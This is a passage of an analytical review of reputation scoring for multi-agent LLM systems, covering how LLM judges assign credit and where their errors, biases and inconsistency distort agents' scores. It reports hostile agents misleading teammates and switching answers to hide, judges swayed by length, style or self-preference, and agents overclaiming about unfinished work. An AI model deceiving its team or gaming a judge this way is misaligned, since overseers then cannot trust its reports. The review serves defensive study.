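| A | 0.35 | 0.518 | 0.10 | 0.512 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.515 | 0.10 | 0.510 |
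| C | 0.20 | 0.510 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.10 | 0.500 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.503 | 0.50 | 0.477 |

The failure lowers E's score to 0.5025 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.50) = 0.477. The changes are small because the members split a maximum change of 10% among them. An agent that takes 40% of the blame for every failure needs 17 failures to lose half its score.

### Honest agents in failed teams, harmful agents in successful ones

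A contribution score measures how much an agent influenced the answer but doesn't distinguish help from harm, as Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The reward determines whether the agent's credibility rises or falls, so an agent that persuades its teammates to give a wrong answer gets a high contribution score and loses credibility. This works well when harmful agents cause failures and honest agents cause successes.

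The method has more trouble with agents that the team ignored. Suppose an honest agent argues for the right answer, the other agents ignore it, and the team fails. A careful judge would give the agent a contribution of 0, and its score would stay the same. A judge that mistakes activity for influence might give it 0.2, and it would lose 2% even though it was right. In a successful team, a harmful agent that argues forcefully for a wrong answer and convinces nobody should also get 0, but if the judge counts the arguing as a contribution, the agent's score rises.

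Shapley values avoid this problem because they can be positive or negative, but they must first be divided by the reward, since they add up to the reward and the update rule requires contributions that add up to 1. Suppose a team gets a reward of −1, and its members have Shapley values of 0.2, −0.7 and −0.5. Without the division, the helpful agent would lose 2% and the most harmful one would gain 7%. Dividing by the reward gives −0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, so the helpful agent's score rises and the other two fall. The paper's formula leaves out this division, although the requirement that contributions add up to 1 implies it.

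The worked examples in Ebrahimi and colleagues' appendix also differ from the printed rule. In one failed task, two agents had contributions of 0, so their scores should have stayed the same, but both rose by about 2%. The numbers fit if the system applies the rule and then rescales all five scores to keep their total about constant, though the paper doesn't mention rescaling.

Rescaling multiplies every score in a team by the same number, so it doesn't change the scores' ratios while the team stays fixed. It does matter if someone compares a score with a threshold or moves an agent to another team. In a team of five, rescaling would raise the score of an agent with a contribution of 0 by about 2% after each complete failure and lower it by about 2% after each complete success, whichever side the agent had argued for. Rescaling may also explain why the researchers describe no cap, although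 they define scores as between 0 and 1. Under the printed rule without rescaling, an agent with a contribution of 0.2 would pass 1 after 36 straight successes.

In the first of these examples, the correct choice was B and the team answered C. The judge assigned 0.40 of the blame to each of two agents, and the researchers present this as a case in which it recognised a hostile agent's influence and spared the honest ones. But a fifth agent, which had answered C throughout, received 0.20 of the blame and kept the highest reputation score in the team.

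In the second example, the correct choice was D and the team again answered C. The judge assigned contributions ranging only from 0.15 to 0.25, so it hardly distinguished between the agents. The agent that had answered C throughout kept its score, while one that ended on D lost the most. The agent that ended on D had answered C three times during the discussion, so it may have helped spread the error. Two examples are too few to show how often the judge gets the shares wrong, but they suggest that assigning blame is hard even when the judge has the full conversation and knows the right answer.

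### What the team experiments found

The main experiments used the team described earlier, with two honest agents and three hostile ones. All five ran on the same small model (Llama 3.2, Mistral or Qwen2.5), and GPT-4o mini was the judge. In the random network, the system drew six links between pairs of agents for each question. In the chain, it lined the agents up by score, and each one talked only to its neighbours.

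The table shows the accuracy that Ebrahimi and colleagues report for coordinators with access to credibility scores. The figures in brackets are the percentage-point gains over the same kind of coordinator without access to the scores.

| Model and network | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, random | 47.5 (+8) | 35.5 (+15) | 40 (+7) | 52 (+51) |
| Llama 3.2, chain | 43 (+20) | 44 (+16) | 32 (+15) | 84 (+20) |
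| Mistral, random | 12 (+6) | 21 (+9) | 11.5 (+5.5) | 86 (+14) |
| Mistral, chain | 13 (+11) | 32 (+6) | 8 (+6) | 77 (−7) |
| Qwen2.5, random | 75.5 (+10.5) | 43 (+25.5) | 65 (no figure) | 59 (+17) |
| Qwen2.5, chain | 60 (+10) | 52 (+10) | 59.8 (+9) | 90 (+5) |

GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder mathematics. The MMLU questions are multiple choice and cover high-school mathematics and statistics. The research questions have no single correct answer, so the judge decides what counts as correct.

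Accuracy rose in 22 of the 23 comparisons. The exception was a 7-point drop for Mistral in a chain on the research questions. According to the paper's text, every model gained 6 to 30 points on every benchmark, but the table shows this loss, a few gains below 6 points and one of 51 points. Gains in nearly every comparison are still good evidence that the scores helped these teams, but the sizes of the gains are less certain because the table has no margins of error.

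Some of the largest gains also start from suspiciously low baselines. Llama gained 51 points on research questions in the random network, where the coordinator without scores got only 1% right. In the chain, the same model got 64% right without scores. Something probably went badly wrong with the random-network baseline, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the scores. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 got 17.5% right without scores, which is worse than guessing among four options. Mistral stayed below the guessing rate in the random network even with scores.

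Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested Llama agents that never talked to each other. In this test, the system used Shapley values to divide credit and a formula to merge the answers. The formula converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaged the lists with the credibility scores as weights, and picked the answer closest to the average. The scores raised full accuracy by 3.6 points on GSM8K, 5.75 on MATH and 2 on MMLU.

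These gains are smaller, perhaps because agents that work alone can't mislead one another. On GSM8K, the silent team got 54% right with equal weights and 57.6% with the scores. The talking teams did worse even with the scores, getting 47.5% in the random network and 43% in the chain. For this model and benchmark, then, removing the discussion helped more than scoring the agents in it. The random network did better on MATH, and the silent team used a different merging method, so this isn't a general case against discussion.

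Scores developed similarly over time in teams with and without conversation, and the researchers conclude from this that the judge's estimates closely follow Shapley values. But the judge and the Shapley formula scored different interactions. A proper test of the claim would use both to divide the credit for the same answers, which is feasible when agents work separately.

### When counting votes works better

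On GSM8K, a plain majority vote, which needs no judge or record of earlier tasks, beat the credibility scores with all three models. Three of the five agents were trying to introduce errors, but they often didn't stick to their wrong answers, so the team could still finish with a majority for the right answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that some hostile agents switched to the correct answer because honest agents persuaded them, and that others did so to hide after misleading the team.

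The researchers blame the result on the difficulty of working out who contributed what to a chain of mathematical reasoning. If the judge gets this wrong, the coordinator sometimes gives a hostile agent the most weight. The scores did beat the majority vote on the multiple-choice questions, so their value depends partly on whether the judge can follow the argument.

In another MMLU test, the researchers varied the number of hostile agents from one to four. Accuracy with the scores stayed within about 2 points of 31%, while the simpler methods never got above 24%. The researchers count this stability as a success, but it's also puzzling, because a team with four honest members should do much better than a team with one. The scores seem to have limited the damage from hostile agents without getting much benefit from additional honest ones. In a further test, which used a chain with four hostile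 agents, the team with scores again did better. But only that team was ordered by credibility, so the test can't separate the benefit of the order from that of the weights.

More communication didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy stopped improving at six links and fell noticeably above seven. Each extra link also lengthens the log the judge reads. Once the log exceeds the judge's limit, another program compresses it, perhaps several times, and may remove the message that changed the team's answer.

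### How much depends on the judge

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested how much the system relies on its judge by replacing GPT-4o mini with the weaker Llama 3.2. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 team fell by a reported 54%. They don't specify whether this is a drop in percentage points or a relative drop, so the new accuracy was either about 21% or about 35%. Both are far below the 65% that the team achieved without any scores, so using scores from a bad enough judge can be worse than using none.

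Some of the damage came from formatting errors. For example, the weak judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five. A program could catch that and prompt the judge again, but it couldn't tell when the judge returned five plausible scores and blamed the wrong agent.

The stronger judge also failed on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. GPT-4o mini received the team's code, a reference solution and a set of tests, but often gave full marks to code that didn't work. On a sample of 50 tasks, a single Llama agent solved 32% before any discussion and 16% after it. The coordinator with credibility scores solved 16% in the chain and 12% in the random network, a difference of only two tasks. In neither case did the scores recover the accuracy lost in discussion. Running the tests would have shown whether the code worked, although the system would still have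 needed a way to divide the credit.

A more capable judge might fix this, but the researchers point out that it might then be better to have the judge do the task itself. They did not test GPT-4o mini answering alone. The judge also had the correct answers to the mathematics questions, which it wouldn't have for a user's new question. A strong judge makes most sense where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where the judge grades only a sample of the work.

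All the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose small ones partly because stronger models are harder for hostile agents to mislead, so the gains might be smaller with current agents, although a better judge might divide the credit more accurately. The researchers also caution that their hostile agents followed simple instructions and became easier to influence over several rounds, while a model trained to deceive might escape detection.

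In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, a 2026 conference paper, Lee, Yun and colleagues take a different approach to the same threat. They study networks in which some agents may be faulty or malicious, and argue that hostile agents can manipulate both a central leader and the confidence that agents claim in their own answers. Their protocol has no leader, and the network filters and refines its answers over repeated rounds. They don't repeat the experiment with credibility scores, so their results don't show whether those gains hold with newer models.

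### Ratings from teammates

A system can also have the agents grade each other. In *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), every selected agent proposes its own solution, and only the other agents rate it. Each agent gets a grade for its own work, so there is no need to divide credit for a joint result. However, an agent gets no credit for improving another agent's solution.

A peer rating counts for more if the rater has a high reputation. Each rater's weight is proportional to e^r, where r is the rater's reputation, from 0 to 1. Suppose three raters with reputations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a solution 90, 80 and 30 points out of 100. Their weights are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so the weighted rating is 74, compared with a plain average of 67.

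This formula gives little protection against dishonest raters, because a reputation of 1 carries only e, or about 2.7, times as much weight as a reputation of 0. If three dishonest raters and two honest ones all start with a reputation of 0.5, the dishonest raters hold 60% of the weight. Even if the system lowers their reputations to 0.1 and raises the honest raters' to 0.9, the dishonest raters still hold 40%. They would hold 14% if weights were directly proportional to reputation.

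The weighted rating, w, then updates the reputation of the agent that did the work. With w rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the rule is

if w reaches the threshold: new reputation = r + 0.1 × w × (1 − r)

if w is below it: new reputation = r − 0.1 × w × r

The second line has the penalty backwards. Below the threshold, an agent with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.025 for work rated 0.5 but only 0.005 for work rated 0.1. Lou and colleagues say that worse work should lose an agent more reputation, so this may be a misprint that isn't in their software. The formula for choosing agents likewise adds an agent's cost to its selection score, although the aim is to prefer cheap agents. It also gives a bonus to agents that the system has rarely chosen, which helps newcomers get a first chance. Agents with a reputation above 0.9 are exempt from further reputation checks, which is risky if their conduct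 can change.

The tests used pools of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-R1 and prompted to show low, medium or high ability. On HumanEval, teams of three chosen by the system solved 84.3% to 92.9% of tasks, depending on the size of the pool. DyLAN, an earlier system in which agents also rate each other, solved 80.2% to 88.3%. On logic puzzles, the system beat DyLAN by 1.5 to 4.3 points. Over 30 programming tasks, the reputations of high-ability agents rose and those of low-ability agents fell.

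DyLAN can identify a weak agent during a task but can't exclude it from later ones, so its lower results are some evidence for keeping a lasting record. But the two systems differ in other ways, and the tables give averages without any measure of spread. More importantly, the published prompts set a level of ability for the part of each agent that does the work, while the part that rates others is always instructed to be strict. The low-ability agents stood in for malicious ones, but the prompts didn't instruct them to lie about their teammates. Lou and colleagues report no separate test of dishonest raters, which reputation-weighted ratings are supposed to guard against.

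### Credit along the chain of work

Larger jobs often pass through many agents, each building on what others have done. *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for very large populations of agents. A coordinating agent splits a request into subtasks and arranges them in a graph of their dependencies. Agents then compete for the subtasks, and a separate evaluator grades each result from 0 to 10.

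A formula called AgentRank uses this graph to spread credit. It resembles PageRank, the method by which Google ranked a web page according to the number and rank of the pages linking to it. Every agent receives 15 points of base credit. It also receives credit from the agents that point to it in the graph, and loses credit where the connection records a failure:

new credit = 15 + 0.85 × (credit passed on for successes) − 0.85 × (credit deducted for failures)

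Suppose agent J has a credit of 100 and positive links to X and Y, with weights of 3 and 1. J passes on 85 points, 75% to X and 25% to Y. X ends with 78.75 and Y with 36.25. A link from an agent with more credit is worth more, so a good result for a respected agent raises a newcomer's credit faster.

Deductions work the same way, so the penalty for a failure depends partly on how many other agents fail at the same time. J's 85 points of blame go only to the agents with negative links from J, in proportion to the weights. If Y has the only negative link, it takes all 85 points and drops to −48.75, whether its failure has a weight of 0.1 or 10, because no other agent shares the blame. If X had failed as badly as Y, each would have lost 42.5 points.

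Nie and colleagues also don't say which direction the links run in AgentRank. Credit should flow from the agent that used a result to the agent that supplied it, so that useful work is rewarded. In the platform's task plans, links run from earlier subtasks to later ones. If AgentRank uses these links without reversing them, it passes credit to the users of good work instead of its suppliers.

Simulations tested the formula using mock tasks and agents with preset abilities. Each round had 100 tasks. After about 200 rounds, or 20,000 tasks, the ranking of agents by total earnings matched their ranking by ability almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.99. A small market would produce far fewer tasks in a reasonable time. In another simulation, one strong and one weak agent joined halfway through, and the strong one quickly gained credit and received more work than most of the established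 agents.

A third simulation mixed excellent, mediocre and malicious agents. The excellent ones ended with 87.5% of the work, the mediocre ones with 9.6% and the malicious ones with 2.9%. But the credit of mediocre agents sometimes fell below that of malicious ones. Nie and colleagues explain that mediocre agents got more tasks and so accumulated more failures, and they present this as a sign of the system's sensitivity. It looks more like a flaw, because the scores would mislead a client choosing between an agent that sometimes fails and one that always delivers very poor work.

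Even with the graph, a judge still has to decide whether each subtask succeeded. In the simulations, the agents' preset abilities determined how well they worked. The results show that AgentRank can recover differences in ability when the feedback reflects them, but the simulations didn't test whether a language model could provide such feedback on real work.

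## How a judge's errors enter the score

The comparison of update rules assumed that every verdict is correct. In practice, a judge fails some good work and passes some bad work. Let s be the probability that it passes good work and f the probability that it passes bad work. If a share p of an agent's work is good, its long-run pass rate is

q = f + p(s − f)

A moving average or a Beta score therefore settles around q, the share of an agent's work that the judge approves, rather than p, the share that is good. If a judge approves 90% of good work (s = 0.9) and 30% of bad work (f = 0.3), an agent whose work is good 90% of the time settles around 0.84, and an agent whose work is good 60% of the time settles around 0.66. The judge's errors multiply every gap between agents by s − f, which is 0.6 here, so the true gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.18.

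Grading more tasks measures q more precisely but doesn't restore the gap. After 1,000 tasks, the better agent's Beta score would have a 95% range of about 0.82 to 0.86, which excludes the true value of 0.90.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same error rates to show that scores are too high for agents whose true success rate is below 0.75 and too low for agents above it. At 0.75, the false passes and false failures cancel out. Scores can only settle between 0.3, for an agent that fails every task, and 0.9, for a flawless one, so a client who requires 0.95 would reject even a flawless agent.

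Noise is also more likely to put the worse agent ahead when the gap is smaller. Under a moving average with a weight of 0.1, the agent at 60% would have the higher score about 1% of the time if every verdict were correct, and nearly 10% of the time with this judge.

The effect of random errors depends on the grading scale. If a judge gives marks out of 10 and is a point too high as often as a point too low, the errors average out over many tasks. A judge that is always a point too generous raises everyone's score equally and doesn't change the ranking until marks reach the top of the scale. With pass or fail verdicts, random errors only partly average out. A judge that reverses 10% of its verdicts at random has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so it treats all agents alike but still shrinks the gap from 0.30 to 0.24.

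### When the errors differ between agents

If s and f are the same for every agent, the better agent still has the higher long-run score, but if they differ between agents, the ranking can reverse. Suppose one agent's work is good 75% of the time, and the judge approves 90% of its good work (s = 0.9) and 30% of its bad work (f = 0.3). Another agent's work is good 60% of the time, and the judge approves 95% of its good work (s = 0.95) and 60% of its bad work (f = 0.6). The better agent's score settles at 0.75 and the worse one's at 0.81. A longer record makes this worse because it makes the wrong ranking look certain.

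Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real models. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Gemma was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8%, but the judge passed Gemma on 69.9% and Qwen on 82.6%.

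On a separate sample, the judge had passed 75% of Gemma's correct work and 99% of Qwen's, along with more than 60% of each model's wrong work. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the ranking, although it belongs to the same family as the model it underrated. Some of these errors may arise because the judge graded the reasoning, while the answer key covers only the final choice. If the judge fails a right answer for poor reasoning, that counts as the judge's mistake.

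An agent's existing score can be another source of unequal errors if the judge is able to see it.

### How the update rule can magnify the errors

Under a multiplicative rule, a lenient judge can raise a score that should fall, as well as compress the scores. With factors of 1.1 and 0.9, the break-even pass rate is 52.5%, so an agent that is right half the time should slowly lose its score. A judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 passes 60% of that agent's work, which raises its score from 0.5 to the cap in about 46 tasks. With this judge, any agent that is right more than 37.5% of the time eventually reaches the cap.

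With f = 0.6, even an agent that is always wrong would get there. A very strict judge causes the opposite problem. If it passes only half of the good work and none of the bad, a flawless agent's score decays towards zero.

Rules that punish failure heavily, such as DynaTrust's, instead magnify the effect of false failures. The designer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of s and f to choose a sensible update rule.

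### How accurately judges grade agents' work

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, measured judges on work that resembles what agents do in practice. They wrote 55 software tasks with 365 requirements and ran three coding agents, all using GPT-4o, on them. Three human experts graded the results, then debated their differences until they reached a consensus.

The researchers compared two kinds of judge with this consensus. One was an ordinary language model. The other was an agent that could map a project's files, find the relevant ones and read them before deciding whether the work met a requirement. The table shows the share of requirements that each judge marked as met when it had no record of the coding agents' steps and, in brackets, how often its verdicts matched the human consensus.

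| Coding agent | Human consensus | Ordinary judge | Agent as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22.1% | 19.4% (84%) | 25.4% (89%) |
| GPT-Pilot | 44.8% | 12.6% (65%) | 53.0% (84%) |
| OpenHands | 42.9% | 11.5% (60%) | 42.6% (90%) |

The ordinary judge ranked MetaGPT first, although the humans had ranked it last by a wide margin. The published rates imply that this judge passed about 58% of MetaGPT's good work and only about 17% of OpenHands's. MetaGPT saved far less code per task than the others, so the judge may have missed evidence in the larger projects. When a requirement counted only if the ones it depended on were also met, MetaGPT came last again, but all three agents scored below 5%.

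The agreement rates also make the ordinary judge look better than it was. A judge that marked every requirement as unmet, without reading anything, would have agreed with the humans on 57% of OpenHands's requirements, only three points less than the ordinary judge.

The agent judge did much better. It matched the consensus about as often as a single human expert, who agreed with it 85% to 89% of the time on average, depending on the coding agent. But it still scored GPT-Pilot too high, which widened GPT-Pilot's lead over OpenHands from two points to ten.

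In another version of the test, the judges also received records of the coding agents' steps. The ordinary judge then passed 43.2% of OpenHands's requirements, almost exactly the human figure, but 29% of its verdicts were wrong and the errors happened to cancel out. The published figures imply that s is about 0.66 and f is about 0.26, so if OpenHands met 90% of the requirements, the same judge would pass only about 62%. An accurate score for one agent is therefore weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

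Other studies also find that a judge's performance varies with the method. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) collected 931 recorded runs of agents that operate phones and used them to test six judging methods with five language models. It reports accuracy of up to 90.9%, but no method was best throughout. It also reports that misjudging even 10% to 15% of runs can substantially change the agents' ranking.

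Long runs are hard to grade because the value of a step depends on what came before. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, notes that a run can last hundreds of steps and that checking the final state ignores how the agent got there. Its judges must work out which subgoal each step served, whether that subgoal was feasible at the time and whether the step made progress. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists errors a judge can make here, such as preferring the longer of two runs even if the extra steps add nothing, or overlooking a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

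Judges do better when they answer small, specific questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge and a human agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 runs, though only one human graded each run. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) split agents' tasks into subgoals and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 between judge and human. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. These values are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted cases that the human called ambiguous as agreement.

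Small errors add up when a reputation depends on the whole task. If a judge is right on 95.7% of criteria and its errors are independent, it gets all ten criteria of a task right only 64% of the time.

### How often a judge repeats its verdict

A judge can also give inconsistent verdicts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on the same material, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reversed about 5% of its verdicts when comparing answers. These reversals were concentrated in close calls. Among items where the verdict ever changed, the reversal rate was about 40%.

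This noise largely averaged out. The main judge ranked the same models at the top in all ten runs, although adjacent models in the middle sometimes swapped places. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less consistent, and changed their top three or top five in about half the comparisons between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed only 0.13% of its verdicts on one of the benchmarks, so the noise depends heavily on the judge.

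Switching to a different judge changed the results more than rerunning the same one. On one benchmark, Gemini and the Sonnet judges ordered 18% to 29% of model pairs differently. On another, average marks differed by about two points out of ten depending on the judge. A marketplace that replaced its judge could therefore change every agent's score even if the agents' work stayed the same.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found more instability in a smaller study with two older OpenAI judges. Each judge compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, which makes reversals more likely. The order of the answers also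 varied at random, so some of the apparent noise may come from a preference for whichever answer appeared first.

Eleven repetitions were enough to recover the judge's majority verdict from 50 trials with 95% probability. That majority can still be wrong, because repetition does not correct errors the judge makes consistently.

On other tasks, judges' consistency varies widely. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three judges gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases on a conversation benchmark. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 classify how honestly agents had reported unfinished work. The model judged 774 agent runs eight times each and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The newer model and the more specific question may both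 have helped.

An occasional reversal matters little in a long record, but much more if a single verdict can remove an agent or release a large payment.

### Preference for related models, length and style

A judge often runs on the same model as some of the agents it grades, which could give those agents a lasting advantage if the judge favors its own model's answers. This favoritism is hard to measure because those answers may get high marks for being better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates favoritism from quality by comparing the judge's marks for its own answers with reference judgments of the same answers.

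*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how judges in medical question answering ranked their own answers with how outside judges ranked those same answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so anonymous grading would be a weak safeguard.

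Not all models favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. Llama and Mistral judges also showed no bias towards their wider model families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that Qwen judges favoured other Qwen models in nine of twelve comparisons.

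Familiarity may be one cause of self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to how predictable the text is to the judge's own model. This would explain why removing the names helps so little, since the wording stays the same.

Even a modest preference for related agents can affect reputations. Suppose a judge accepts good work at the same rate for every agent (s = 0.9), but accepts bad work at a rate of f = 0.4 for related agents and 0.3 for the rest. A related agent whose work is good 70% of the time would score 0.75, the same as an unrelated agent whose work is good 75% of the time.

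Length and style can have similar effects. Studies that Ayyagari and Yagubyan review found that judges respond to an answer's length, its formatting and even its use of bullet points. Ayyagari also checked 15 comparisons between models against the order suggested by their makers' product tiers, public rankings and similar evidence. All the judges contradicted two of the expected results, and answer length may explain one of those disagreements. An agent that writes long, tidy reports might therefore earn a better reputation than one that does equally good work but describes it briefly.

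### Correcting scores with human labels

If s and f are known, the scoring system can undo the compression by solving the first formula for p:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

A score of 0.84 from the judge in the example becomes (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.9. Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. To estimate s and f, people grade a sample of work that the judge has also graded.

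Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two numbers. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, a judge that accepts most answers may look accurate when the agent is usually right. If an agent is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate. But its s and f are both 1, so its verdicts contain no information about the agent and the formula would divide by zero.

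The correction also carries uncertainty from the human sample into the score, and having the judge grade more tasks does not remove it. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad pieces of work to measure the error rates of the judge in the example. Even if the judge then graded an unlimited number of tasks, the better agent's corrected score would be 0.90 with a margin of about 0.09 either way. If people instead graded 200 pieces of the agent's own work, the margin would be about 0.04.

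Lee and colleagues studied this trade-off with seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat direct human grading with the same number of labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

The correction becomes more attractive when one labelled sample can serve hundreds of agents, which requires the judge to have the same s and f for all of them. But then the formula stretches every score in the same way, so it can make the scores meaningful without changing any agent's rank. It also stretches the noise. Under a moving average with a weight of 0.1, the standard deviation of the better agent's score would rise from 0.08 to 0.14.

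If s and f differ between agents, applying the same correction to all of them can make the comparison less accurate. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma was truly 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Fiedler then corrected both models with error rates measured only on Qwen's work, which put Gemma 33 points behind. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave a 95% range from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, which is too wide to show which model was better.

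Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts with the human grades for each model's own work and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine them, giving the verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 to 15 points, about three times the true lead.

Lee and colleagues tested whether correcting a judge's scores helps recover the human ranking of six models, and the results were mixed across 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw scores never produced the correct order, while the corrected scores did in 37% of the splits. With GPT-4.1, correction lowered the success rate from 86% to 46%, because the small human sample added more noise than the correction removed. With four times as many human labels, correction raised the rate from 61% to 75%.

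A system that corrects its scores therefore needs labels for each type of agent, and new labels when an agent or the judge changes. The expense of labelling makes the most sense for agents that do a lot of similar work.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each have s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and their errors are independent, a majority of them passes good work with probability 0.97 and bad work with probability 0.22. The gap between the scores of the agents at 90% and 60% would then be about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for one judge and a true gap of 0.30. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the panel costs three times as much as one judge and produces the same scores.

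Majority voting doesn't correct the errors of judges that are usually wrong about bad work. If three independent judges each pass bad work 60% of the time (f = 0.6), the majority passes it 65% of the time.

Zhuge and colleagues found a large benefit from majority voting among their human experts. On GPT-Pilot's work, the three experts individually erred on about 9%, 13% and 24% of requirements, while their majority vote was wrong on only 6%, which is close to what independent errors would produce. But the comparison favours the majority, because the answers treated as correct were a consensus that the same three experts reached later.

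Language models may make less varied errors. In the biology test, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B come from different companies, yet each passed only 75% of Gemma 3's correct work but at least 97% of Qwen's. A panel of the two would still have put the wrong model first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of automated grader, and its subtitle describes the language models as "wrong in the same places". Before using a panel, an operator should check on human-labelled work how often its members make the same mistake.

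### Tests, abstentions and appeals

A program can check the results of some work by running code or inspecting a database. Such checks usually reduce false passes, but they may reject good work done in an unexpected way. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic evaluation with expert grades for more than 1,300 runs of web agents and found that rule-based checks tended to reject many valid runs. These checks therefore made some agents look less successful than expert grades did.

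A system can combine code with a judge. In the study of unfinished work, code first calculated which files each agent had opened, and the judge received only the runs in which some files had not been opened. This limits the judge's errors to the part of the work that code can't check.

A judge can abstain when it is unsure and refer the case to a person. Some evidence suggests that judges can identify unstable cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran a grader called Jev, which gives the probability that an answer meets a criterion, five times on the same answers. About 3% of its verdicts changed on one test set, and in every case the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. Referring these cases to people would have removed the instability but wouldn't have caught errors the grader made with confidence.

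The update rule also has to account for tasks on which the judge abstains. If it skips them, the scores of agents that take difficult work leave out the tasks that would distinguish those agents. If it counts each one as half a pass, those agents' scores move towards 0.5. Having people grade these tasks avoids both problems, as long as there are few enough of them to afford it.

An appeal lets an agent's owner challenge a verdict. Owners have little reason to challenge a false pass, so appeals mainly correct false failures. If appeals reversed every false failure by the judge in the example, s would rise to 1 while f stayed at 0.3. The two agents' scores would become 0.93 and 0.72, and the gap of 0.21 would be a small improvement. To correct false passes, clients who received bad work would also need the right to appeal.

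The second judge must also be more accurate than the first. Suppose owners appeal every failure to another judge with the same error rates and independent errors. Good work would then pass 99% of the time, but bad work would pass 51% of the time. The gap between the agents' scores would shrink to 0.14, making them less informative.

Human review is slower but can use new evidence. Zhuge and colleagues' experts spent about 58 hours on their first grades and another 28.5 hours settling their disagreements. In those discussions, they changed their minds when a colleague pointed out something they had missed. An automated judge may not benefit similarly from its earlier verdicts. When the researchers gave their agent judge a memory of them, it performed worse because one mistake could lead to others.

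### Why not have the judge do the work?

Ebrahimi and colleagues object that a judge good enough to grade the agents might do better to take over their task. This objection applies to all these systems. Using a weaker judge doesn't solve the problem, because a team can do worse with that judge's scores than with no scores.

One reply is that checking can be easier than solving. In the software study, the best coding agents met only about 29% of the requirements when prerequisites counted, whereas the agent judge matched the human consensus on 84% to 92% of its verdicts across both versions of the test. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because when most of the work is bad, a judge can agree with humans by failing most of it. But the implied rates for OpenHands, s of about 0.89 and f of about 0.08, show that the judge could tell good work from bad.

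The agent judge's full evaluation also cost less, at about $31, than running one coding agent on all the tasks (about $211 on average) or having humans grade the work (an estimated $1,298). The researchers didn't ask the judge to write the software, so they couldn't measure how well it would have done.

The reply is weaker for work that is hard to check. A judge may need the same knowledge as the author to grade a diagnosis or legal advice. In the biology test, the judges had no answer key and passed between 45% and 65% of the wrong answers. The objection is strong for such tasks unless the judge has something the agent lacks, such as a reference solution or more time to look for evidence.

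Another reply is that a persistent score lets the system judge only a sample of an agent's work. Suppose a strong model costs $10 per task, whether it does the work or grades it, and a weaker agent costs $1. For 1,000 tasks, the strong model would cost $10,000. The weaker agent would cost $1,000, and having the strong model grade a random tenth of its work would add another $1,000. The 100 verdicts would measure the agent's pass rate to within about seven percentage points.

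Sampling saves money but lets mistakes through. If the weaker agent is right 90% of the time, about 100 of its 1,000 results will be wrong, and the judge will check only about ten of them. Even if the strong model never made a mistake, this arrangement would still cost less overall as long as each error cost the client less than $80.

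## When a good record does not predict the next task

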